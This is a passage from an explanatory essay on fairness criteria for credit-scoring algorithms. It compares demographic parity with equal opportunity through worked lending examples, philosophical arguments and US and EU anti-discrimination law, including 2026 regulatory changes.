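The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities, so any large gap in the records is a distortion. Friedler and colleagues measure the difference between groups by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance you would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's. To match Group B's distribution, 300 people in Group A would have to move from the high band to the middle, lowering their chance of repayment by 30 points, and 300 from the middle band to the low, lowering theirs by 40. The average over 1,000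 people is 21 points, so the two groups are not equal in this sense.

Friedler and colleagues prove that a rule that gives the groups equal results does not discriminate if the groups are equal. If they are not, the rule discriminates against the group with the better true qualities. Demographic parity therefore fits the worldview that the groups are equal. In a later article, *The (Im)possibility of fairness* (2021), they match equal error rates with the worldview that the data reflect people's true qualities, because those criteria treat the recorded outcomes as correct.

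This pairing is a little too simple. Blum and Stangl showed that equal opportunity can also lead to the best rule if the groups would repay at the same rate and random errors hide some of Group B's repayers. If true repayment rates are equal, a perfect predictor satisfies both criteria. Taken literally, "we're all equal" is a reason to use demographic parity when outcomes are unreliable, but it does not show that equal opportunity would be wrong if the lender could measure it properly.

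The criteria require different decisions when the groups really do differ. For this case, Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the decision-maker should treat the groups as if they were equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. Following the economist John Roemer, they suggest that the choice depends on when in a person's life society should level the playing field. A college could judge applicants by their achievements so far or by their potential at birth, or it could use admissions to offset differences in social class.

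### Real differences with unjust causes

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the two readings need separate treatment. They add a fourth space for people's potential at birth. They call everything that turns equal potential into unequal abilities "life's bias", and distinguish it from bias in measuring those abilities.

A lending case from Reuben Binns illustrates the difference between measurement bias and life's bias. In this case, records show that women have repaid less often than men. One possible explanation is that lenders gave men more time to pay, which is measurement bias. Another is that women are more often single parents and so find it harder to repay, which is life's bias. Better records would remove a gap caused by measurement bias but not one caused by life's bias.

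People disagree about how much of life's bias is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not themselves responsible. The philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, provided that social class does not shape them and that institutions do as much as possible for the worst off. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no injustice to other children, even if this gives their own children an advantage and is more common in some cultures. Two people can therefore agree about why Group B repays less often and still disagree about demographic parity.

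Hertweck and colleagues give counterexamples in which demographic parity is wrong even though the differences between groups are unjust, and others in which it is right without such an injustice. They therefore reject the natural rule of requiring demographic parity when groups have equal potential but look different because of measurement bias or unjust life's bias.

In the lending example, past injustice may give Group B a claim to help, but more loans may be a poor way to provide it if defaults damage credit scores so badly that the additional borrowers end up worse off on average.

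### Approving the wrong people

Dwork and colleagues object that demographic parity does not control which members of each group get approved. The lender could approve Group A's high band and, in Group B, the whole low band plus 200 people from the middle. It would approve 600 people in each group, but only 200 in Group B would repay, compared with 450 if it approved the highest scorers. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the lender creates a bad record for Group B that it can later use to justify refusing the group. They mention a milder version in hiring, where firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

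The same thing can happen without malice. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and those in the other go into finance. A firm that looks for talent only in finance can hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the most talented people in the first group. Hardt and colleagues add that a predictor may select poorly within a group because it was trained on little data about that group.

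The usual reply is that a lender constrained by demographic parity still wants to make money, so it will approve the applicants with the highest scores first in each group. This is a good answer only when the scores are informative and the lender is sincere.

Dwork and colleagues propose a stronger remedy they call "fair affirmative action", which combines demographic parity with a requirement to treat similar people within each group similarly. The method matches members of the disadvantaged group with members of the other group, keeping the differences between them as small as possible, and then gives the disadvantaged members the decisions their counterparts receive. If the lender in the example matched people by rank, the top 600 in Group B would be matched with Group A's high band and get loans.

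Equal opportunity would prevent the worst abuse, because the badly chosen 600 include only 200 repayers, or 38% of those in Group B, while the lender approves 73% of the repayers in Group A. But it allows a weaker form, in which the lender uses its scores for Group A and approves 73% of Group B's applicants by lottery. The true positive rates would be equal, although 90% of Group A's loans and only 53% of Group B's would be repaid. Equalized odds would forbid this, because the false positive rate would be 73% in Group B and 23% in Group A. Dwork and colleagues' objection is therefore a reason to check how a lender selects people under both demographic parity and equal opportunity. *Machine learning fairness notions* also finds that decision-makers can game several criteria, though demographic parity is particularly vulnerable.

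### Repayment as a measure of what people deserve

Critics of equal opportunity object in turn that it accepts the outcome as a just basis for comparison. Someone who would default because discrimination left their family without savings does not count towards the true positive rate. The criterion leaves out the 470 people in Group B who would default, for this reason or others, compared with 260 in Group A. Equal opportunity therefore protects fewer members of a group when past exclusion did more damage to the group's ability to repay.

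Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018) make this assumption explicit in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. They divide the causes of a person's success into circumstances, for which the person is not accountable, and "effort", which covers everything for which the person is accountable and may include talent. They compare the benefit a person actually receives, *A*, with the benefit the person deserves for their effort, *D*. In their framework, a fair predictor should distribute the difference, *U* = *A* − *D*, without regard to circumstances.

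Under the condition called Rawlsian equality of opportunity, *U* must have the same distribution in every group among people with the same *D*. Each fairness criterion then corresponds to a different choice of *A* and *D*.

| Criterion | Deserved benefit, *D* | Actual benefit, *A* | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The decision | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The true outcome | The decision | Rawlsian |
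| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | Whether the decision is wrong | Rawlsian |
| Equal repayment rates among people with the same decision | The decision | The true outcome | Luck egalitarian |

Equal opportunity rests on the moral assumption that everyone who would repay a loan equally deserves one. Heidari and colleagues warn that outcomes may reflect past injustice, so a developer should examine this assumption before using equalized odds. They also reinterpret the impossibility results. If two criteria rest on incompatible views of what people deserve, usually at most one view is acceptable in a given setting, so the lender has no moral need to satisfy both criteria.

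The table's justification for demographic parity is awkward for lending, because if everyone deserves a loan equally, fairness gives the lender no reason to prefer people who would repay. Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism supports the criterion better. Roemer compares people by their rank within their own group, because circumstances affect the group's whole distribution of effort. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, Alice has five years of education and Anna three, while Ben has seven and Bob five. The Rawlsian view treats Alice like Bob, because both have five years, while Roemer's view treats her like Ben, because each ranks first among the applicants of their own sex.

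Applied to loans, Roemer's approach leads to demographic parity. The 500th-ranked applicant in Group A is in the high band and the 500th in Group B is in the middle band, but under this approach they should have the same chance of a loan. If this is true at every rank, the two groups must have equal approval rates. But the approach assumes that the entire difference between the groups is due to circumstances. Hertweck and colleagues find this plausible for groups with equal potential, since it would be strange if one group's members just happened to make worse choices.

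### Two scenarios with identical statistics

Data on decisions, outcomes and group membership are not enough to tell an auditor whether a gap is unjust. Hardt and colleagues show this with two imaginary cases, one based on ancestry and one on wealth. In both, half of the applicants belong to an advantaged group (protected attribute *A* = 1) and half to a disadvantaged one (*A* = −1). The outcome *Y* is 1 for repayment and −1 for default. In the advantaged group, 88% of applicants would repay, compared with 12% in the disadvantaged group.

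In the ancestry scenario, the lender sees each applicant's financial record, *X*, which equals *Y* plus random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It also sees an ancestor's profession, which merely reveals the group. Because the groups repay at such different rates, the most accurate score adds group membership to the record:

*R* = *X* + *A*

In the wealth scenario, the lender sees only wealth, *W*, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment:

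P(*Y*=1|*W*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*W*))

The most accurate score is now *R* = *W*. The advantaged group is wealthier on average, but the lender does not use group membership.

The two scores have the same distribution. In the ancestry scenario, *X* is centred on 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters, so within each group *R* is a mixture of two bell curves centred on *A* + 1 and *A* − 1. Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution in the wealth scenario. By Bayes' rule, the chance of repayment at a given *R* in the ancestry scenario is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2*R*)), as it is in the wealth scenario. The joint distribution of group, score and outcome is therefore the same in both.

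The table shows what happens if the lender approves everyone with a score above 0, the score at which the chance of repayment is 50%, and what happens if it first subtracts *A* from the score.

| Score used | True positive rate, advantaged | True positive rate, disadvantaged | False positive rate, advantaged | False positive rate, disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | 97.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
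| *R* − *A* | 84.1% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Subtracting *A* satisfies equalized odds in both scenarios, but many people would welcome it in the ancestry scenario and hesitate over it in the wealth scenario. In the ancestry scenario, the lender stops considering people's ancestors and judges everyone by their financial record. In the wealth scenario, the lender starts considering group membership, requiring wealth above 1 from advantaged applicants and above −1 from the others. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a form of "corrective discrimination".

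An auditor who could see the features would still have to know what they mean and which ones cause repayment, because all three could appear in the same dataset, with wealth equal to the sum of the other two. Demographic parity has the same limitation, since it uses even less information. The corrected score still approves 76% of the advantaged group and 24% of the other, and an auditor cannot tell from those rates whether wealth or ancestry is responsible for the gap.

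### Whether fairness requires equal rates

Some philosophers conclude that most statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) considers eleven of them, including demographic parity and equal true positive rates, and argues that a perfectly fair predictor can violate all of them except perhaps calibration, even when base rates are equal. The argument uses coin flips, where everyone can agree on the true chances.

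Suppose 100 people in each of two rooms hold coins, each labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 50 at 80%, 50 at 20% | 75 at 60%, 25 at 20% |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted heads | 50 | 75 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% |

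The predictor violates demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Yet it uses the best possible information about every coin and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Hedden accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of unfairness, but not that they are unfair in themselves. Long (2020) had already argued in *Fairness in machine learning* against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

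In a 2020 proposal that Hedden describes, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a more modest use of error rates. She treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as potential evidence of unfairness rather than proof. If a predictor errs on the side of caution for one group and not for the other, its designers may care less about mistakes that hurt the first group.

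In the lending example, the common cut-off gives a false positive rate that is 0.85 times the false negative rate in Group A but only 0.13 times in Group B. The lender weighs the two errors the same way for both groups, although the ratios make it seem much more cautious towards Group B. The ratios differ because more of Group B's repayers have middle or low scores. An auditor cannot tell from the ratios whether this is due to thin credit files, past discrimination or something harmless, but the difference is a reason to investigate.

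Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi replied to Hedden in a paper that Hertweck (2023) summarises in *People are not coins*. As its title indicates, they hold that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Loans differ from coin flips because the label on a coin gives its exact chance of landing heads, whereas a credit score reflects only what the lender knows. Applicants in the middle band have a 60% chance of repayment on average, but better information might separate them into good and bad risks. If lenders have collected less information about one group, that neglect may cause unequal error rates. Hedden's example shows that unequal rates are not always unfair, but real lenders rarely have information as good as the labels on the coins.

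Hedden's argument is also mainly about predictions, not the decisions people make with them. A supporter of demographic parity could accept that the credit score is fair and still argue that justice requires a different distribution of loans.

Calibration is also disputed. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard. It recommends being open to correcting unequal false positive rates.

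The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection, that an algorithm's statistical properties are only vaguely connected to what happens to people. He argues that researchers should instead study the organisation that uses the algorithm and the politics around it. The lending simulations support part of this argument, because women gradually stopped applying and the true positive rates did not show the growing difference in who received loans. But error rates can still reveal problems inside an organisation, such as a lender's rejection of far more good applicants from one group.

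### Equality by making a group worse off

Both criteria compare groups, so a lender can satisfy them by treating one group worse without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. It happened in the lending example when a default cost 4.6 and the lender met equal opportunity only by cutting approvals in Group A.

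Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than white ones. Its designers can first move some uncertain Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further changes would create too many false alarms, they can close any remaining gap only by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk". More white patients would then go without follow-up care, and no Black patient would benefit.

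Levelling down is a predictable result of maximising accuracy under an equality constraint. Predictions are least certain for people near the cut-off, so changing their decisions reduces accuracy the least. Reversing a few such decisions in both groups therefore usually loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group to the other's level. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on census and German credit data. In both cases, the methods closed the gap partly by lowering the rate for the better-off group. Researchers can easily miss this because they often report only the gap, not each group's rate.

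Mittelstadt and colleagues object that levelling down harms people unnecessarily, shows a lack of equal concern for them and can increase stigma. They add that it misses an opportunity to help disadvantaged groups and that many theories of justice reject it. Heidari and colleagues note that even some egalitarian philosophers would allow an inequality that benefits the worst-off group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative complaints, which helps explain the objection to levelling down. A creditworthy applicant in Group B can make the comparative complaint that the lender treats similar people in Group A better. They can also make the non-comparative complaint that they were refused a loan they would repay, whoever else gets one. Levelling down resolves the first complaint but not the second, and it gives people in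 Group A a new non-comparative complaint.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses for the better-off group that do not produce a gain for the other group. If the lender had money for only 900 loans, it could not approve more people in Group B without refusing some in Group A, so the objection would not apply to those refusals.

They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equality. Suppose a regulator required the lender to approve at least 70% of the repayers in each group. Group A already exceeds this at 73%, so nobody there would lose a loan. In Group B, the lender would have to approve about 168 people from the middle band, of whom about 101 would repay and 67 would default. The lender's profit would fall from 630 to about 596 if a default costs 2, and from 400 to about 194 if it costs 4.6, compared with 320 under equal opportunity in the latter case.

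## How lending law treats the two criteria

Neither of the two main US laws against discrimination in lending names a statistical measure of fairness, such as equal approval rates or equal true positive rates, so neither expressly requires demographic parity or equal opportunity. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974, covers every kind of credit and prohibits discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and on a few other grounds. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans.

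### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for instance by requiring a higher score from women than from men. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. The common cut-off in the lending example is neutral, but it approves 60% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

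A disparate impact case has three steps. First, the person suing shows that a policy has a disproportionately bad effect on a protected group. The lender can then answer that the policy meets a legitimate business need. Even if it does, the lender loses if it could reasonably have met that need just as well with a policy that had a less disparate effect.

The first step resembles a test of demographic parity because it usually compares approval rates, but unequal rates are not enough to decide the case. The lender in the example could reply that each loan in the middle band loses 0.2 on average, and it would probably win unless someone found a better way to select borrowers.

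Equal opportunity has a looser parallel in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 employment case in which the Supreme Court held that the proper comparison was with people qualified for the jobs in question. Equal opportunity also compares only qualified people, but it defines them by whether they would repay, which nobody knows at the time of application.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal test based on approval rates comes from employment law. Under guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. Lenders often use this rule of thumb, although the guidelines do not apply to credit. The table shows the rule applied to the example, with Group A's approval rate kept at 60% and its true positive rate at 73.0%.

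| Rule for Group B | Approval rate | Ratio to Group A | True positive rate | Lender's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cut-off | 30.0% | 0.50 | 50.9% | 630 |
| Just enough to pass the four-fifths rule | 48.0% | 0.80 | 71.3% | 594 |
| Equal opportunity | 49.5% | 0.83 | 73.0% | 591 |
| Demographic parity | 60.0% | 1.00 | 84.9% | 570 |

With these numbers, the four-fifths rule is much closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. This is a coincidence, because the rule doesn't depend on which applicants would repay.

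A ratio can also lead to a different conclusion than the percentage-point gap that researchers usually report. Approval rates of 100% and 80% pass the four-fifths rule with a gap of 20 points, while rates of 10% and 5% fail it with a gap of 5.

The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which are probably the same ones.

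### Cut-offs that differ by group

The simplest way to meet either criterion is to set a separate cut-off for each group, but a US lender that did this by race or sex would probably be engaging in disparate treatment, even if it meant to help the disadvantaged group. Two applicants with the same score could get different decisions because of their race or sex.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under ECOA. The official commentary, reissued in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a credit scoring system to use age but no other protected attribute. The CFPB also considers that a loan program open only to people who share a protected attribute would be disparate treatment if ECOA did not exempt it. A lower cut-off for one race would be hard to distinguish from such a program, even if the lender did not use race in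 the score.

Age is a partial exception, because a scoring system may favour elderly applicants but may not count their age against them. A lender could therefore lower its cut-off for elderly applicants if their true positive rate were below that of younger applicants, but it could not raise the cut-off to close the gap if their rate were higher.

Methods that use the protected attribute only during training probably carry less legal risk, because the finished model can score a new applicant without data on their group. Regulation B does not address these methods directly, and someone could still object that the developer considered race when building the model.

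Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending, so many estimate their applicants' demographics from other information, a practice called proxy analysis. Several commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could keep doing this to check their own compliance. The Bureau declined, saying such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A lender that uses proxy analysis to measure either criterion must therefore do so without that assurance.

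### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA has long allowed special purpose credit programs, in which a lender sets aside credit on special terms for a disadvantaged group with a particular social need. Under the old version of Regulation B, a for-profit lender had to write a plan showing that these people probably would not get the credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms. It could then require participants to have a protected attribute in common, such as race. In the lending example, the lender could have used such a program for Group B's middle band to meet either criterion.

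The Bureau's new rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, closes this route for most purposes. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may still use other protected attributes, such as religion or marital status, but only with evidence that each participant would otherwise be refused because of that attribute. Someone in the middle band would usually be refused for a low score, so this option would rarely apply. The ban does not cover non-profit lenders' programs or programs that other laws expressly authorise.

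The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for underserved groups. Volkova (2026) reports in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven other agencies withdrew guidance in August that had encouraged such programs since 2022. Place (2026) found in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had already begun to close their programs.

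### The end of the effects test under ECOA

The same rule removes disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", from the Bureau's interpretation of ECOA. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, an analysis by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes this as a break with nearly 50 years of practice. In the Bureau's view, neutral criteria now violate ECOA only if they are proxies designed or applied with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected attribute.

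This matters for predictors because training can introduce proxies that nobody intended. In the earlier example of false records, addresses were such a proxy. Group B's applicants could have challenged the use of addresses under the old rule without proving a motive, but under the new rule they would have to show that the lender used addresses in order to disadvantage them.

The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis but contains no phrase that refers to the effects of an action. The Supreme Court has paid close attention to such phrases in allowing disparate impact claims under several other statutes. The employment law it interpreted in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits sellers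 and landlords from making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports rather than the statute's wording.

Critics reply that Congress plainly meant ECOA to cover unintentional discrimination. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a creditor's practices, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. ECOA also requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which suggests that some violations are not. The Bureau answers that intention comes in degrees, and that the statute's text outweighs committee reports. Critics also note that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

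The Bureau's reading of ECOA is hardest to reconcile with the section of the Fair Housing Act that deals with mortgages. Like ECOA, that section prohibits lenders from discriminating and does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that it allows disparate impact claims. The Bureau distinguishes the two laws by their exemptions. The Fair Housing Act lets property appraisers consider factors other than race and the other protected attributes, an exemption that would be pointless if the Act prohibited only disparate treatment. ECOA's exemptions protect only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a score.

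The distinction is serious because the Supreme Court relied on the appraiser exemption. But the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after it first passed that section. This is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's own premise that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it.

Few appeals courts have examined whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. By the Bureau's count, two have found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The Bureau considers these rulings weak because they did not analyse the statute's text closely.

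### Whether disparate impact forces lenders to balance groups

The Bureau also argues that disparate impact rules push lenders to do what ECOA prohibits. A lender that fears a lawsuit may adjust its policies until the groups' results look similar, which means taking race into account. The Bureau thinks this could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It adds that the threat of liability may discourage lenders from trying new methods, including AI models, that could expand access to credit.

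The concern would be stronger if the law required equal approval rates. A lender that can justify its cut-off does not have to equalise anything, although it might do so anyway if it doubts that it would win in court. Critics pointed out that the Bureau gave no examples of this. They also argued that credit differs from university admissions because approving one applicant does not require refusing another. That is true of a lender with ample funds. But in the example with expensive defaults, a profit-maximising lender that had to equalise approval rates would refuse half of the Group A applicants it would otherwise approve.

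Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Many warned that discrimination by automated models would be almost impossible to prove without disparate impact claims, because a model has no motive for a court to examine. The Bureau replied that people can still sue over the deliberate use of proxies, and that Congress chose to leave any remaining gap in protection.

A third change in the rule affects who applies. Regulation B used to prohibit acts and practices that discouraged people from applying because of a protected attribute. It now covers only words and images that would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms. Rouzer (2026) says in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the old version stopped lenders from deliberately avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised. Demographic parity and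 equal opportunity cannot detect this kind of exclusion when they are measured among applicants.

### Lawsuits and federal enforcement

Two lawsuits challenge the Bureau's rule. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening an existing legal battle. The plaintiffs object to all three changes: the end of the effects test, the limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrower rule on discouragement. The Bureau wrote the rule to let each part survive if a court struck down another, so a court could lift the limits on credit programs without restoring the effects test, or the reverse.

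Other federal agencies have adopted the Bureau's position. In an opinion dated 12 June 2026, the Justice Department (2026) concluded that ECOA creates liability only for intentional discrimination, though it accepted that a disparate impact may sometimes be a sign of such discrimination.

On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would stop bringing disparate impact claims. It now says that it exceeded its authority when it brought such claims under ECOA and under its general power to prohibit unfair business practices. It also applied the decision to past cases, voting 2–0 to relax obligations it had imposed on two car dealership groups, Napleton and Passport, and on an individual formerly linked to a third. The FTC will still pursue disparate treatment in lending, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*.

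Courts have the final say on what ECOA means, as the Bureau acknowledges, and borrowers can sue without an agency's help. But ECOA protects a lender that follows a Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A borrower refused credit under the new rule might therefore convince a court that the rule is invalid and still recover nothing.

### The Fair Housing Act and state law

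The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, and no agency can overrule that decision. Mortgage applicants can therefore still bring disparate impact claims, but people seeking credit cards, car loans or most business loans cannot. Federal enforcement is likely to be weak even for mortgages, since the housing department is also relying less on disparate impact. States have resisted some of these changes. Lattof (2026), in *Mass. AG Wins Fair Housing Lawsuit*, reports that Massachusetts and 15 other states stopped proposed federal changes that could have weakened protection against housing discrimination.

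States can also apply their own laws to other kinds of credit. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. Using this rate, like using the address in the lending example, meant judging applicants partly by the records of people around them. Earnest agreed to test its models and set up a system for overseeing them.

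New Jersey has gone further and adopted a general rule on disparate impact. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the court agrees, its reasoning could threaten similar rules in other states. For now, a lender that operates nationally has good reason to keep testing for disparate impact, whatever the federal agencies do.

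### The search for less discriminatory alternatives

The last step of a disparate impact case is to determine whether the lender could have met its needs by less disparate means. For a predictor, the alternative is usually another model. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different predictions for individual applicants, so some may have smaller gaps between groups. A lender that finds and adopts such a model can reduce disparities without setting separate cut-offs for each group.

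Suppose the lender in the example adds records of rent payments to its model. The records split each group's middle band of 300 into 150 people with an 80% chance of repayment and 150 with a 40% chance. The lender now also approves the 150 people in each group with an 80% chance.

| | Old model | Model with rent records |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, Group A and Group B | 600 and 300 | 750 and 450 |
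| Gap in approval rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 22 points | 16 points |
| Profit | 630 | 750 |

The new model is more profitable and approves more people in both groups. Whether it is less discriminatory depends on the measure. The gap in true positive rates shrinks by about 6 points and the ratio of approval rates improves, but the demographic parity gap doesn't change. The choice between the two criteria can therefore affect a legal case, even though the statutes mention neither.

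*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a systematic method for this search. The method covers only linear models, which add up a weighted score from an applicant's features. It looks for the model with the smallest disparity whose error rates stay within limits set by the lender's business needs, and either produces a better model or proves that no better linear model exists within those limits. Such a proof could help a lender defend itself, since an ordinary search can miss a better model that exists. But the proof does not cover other types of model or new data such as the rent records. One of the paper's measures of disparity is the largest gap between groups in false negative rates, which is the equal opportunity gap if "positive" means repayment.

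A model that looks less discriminatory on past cases may not be less discriminatory for new applicants. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas argue that this makes a purely numerical definition unworkable, and that the legal standard has to depend on what search for a less discriminatory model would have been reasonable. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search, but find these limits weak.

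Biased records create a further problem, because the lender uses them to judge whether an alternative meets its business needs. In the earlier case of false records, the lender refused everyone in Group B. Based on those records, approving the group's high band would appear to cut profit from 420 to 360, although it would actually raise profit to 630. The lender could therefore reject the alternative as too expensive, and a court that relied on the same records might accept this defence.

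The Bureau's rule removes the effects test from its interpretation of ECOA, including the question of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The rule may also make it riskier for lenders to search for such alternatives voluntarily. The new commentary covers neutral criteria used as proxies to advantage a group as well as to disadvantage one, so an applicant who was denied a loan could argue that the lender chose its model to advantage another group. That argument would be weaker if the lender could defend the model on profit alone, as it could with one that uses rent records, than if it chose the model only to narrow a racial gap.

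### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral practice that puts people of one sex or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. As in the United States, unequal approval rates can therefore be grounds for starting a case, but they are not enough to decide it. For example, the Dutch human rights institute uses proportional representation, a form of demographic parity, to assess whether there are grounds for a case.

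The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their developers must examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them. Lenders that use the systems must assess their effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

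The Act does not name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap, so developers have to choose a measure and justify it. Measuring either criterion requires sensitive data such as ethnic origin, which the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.
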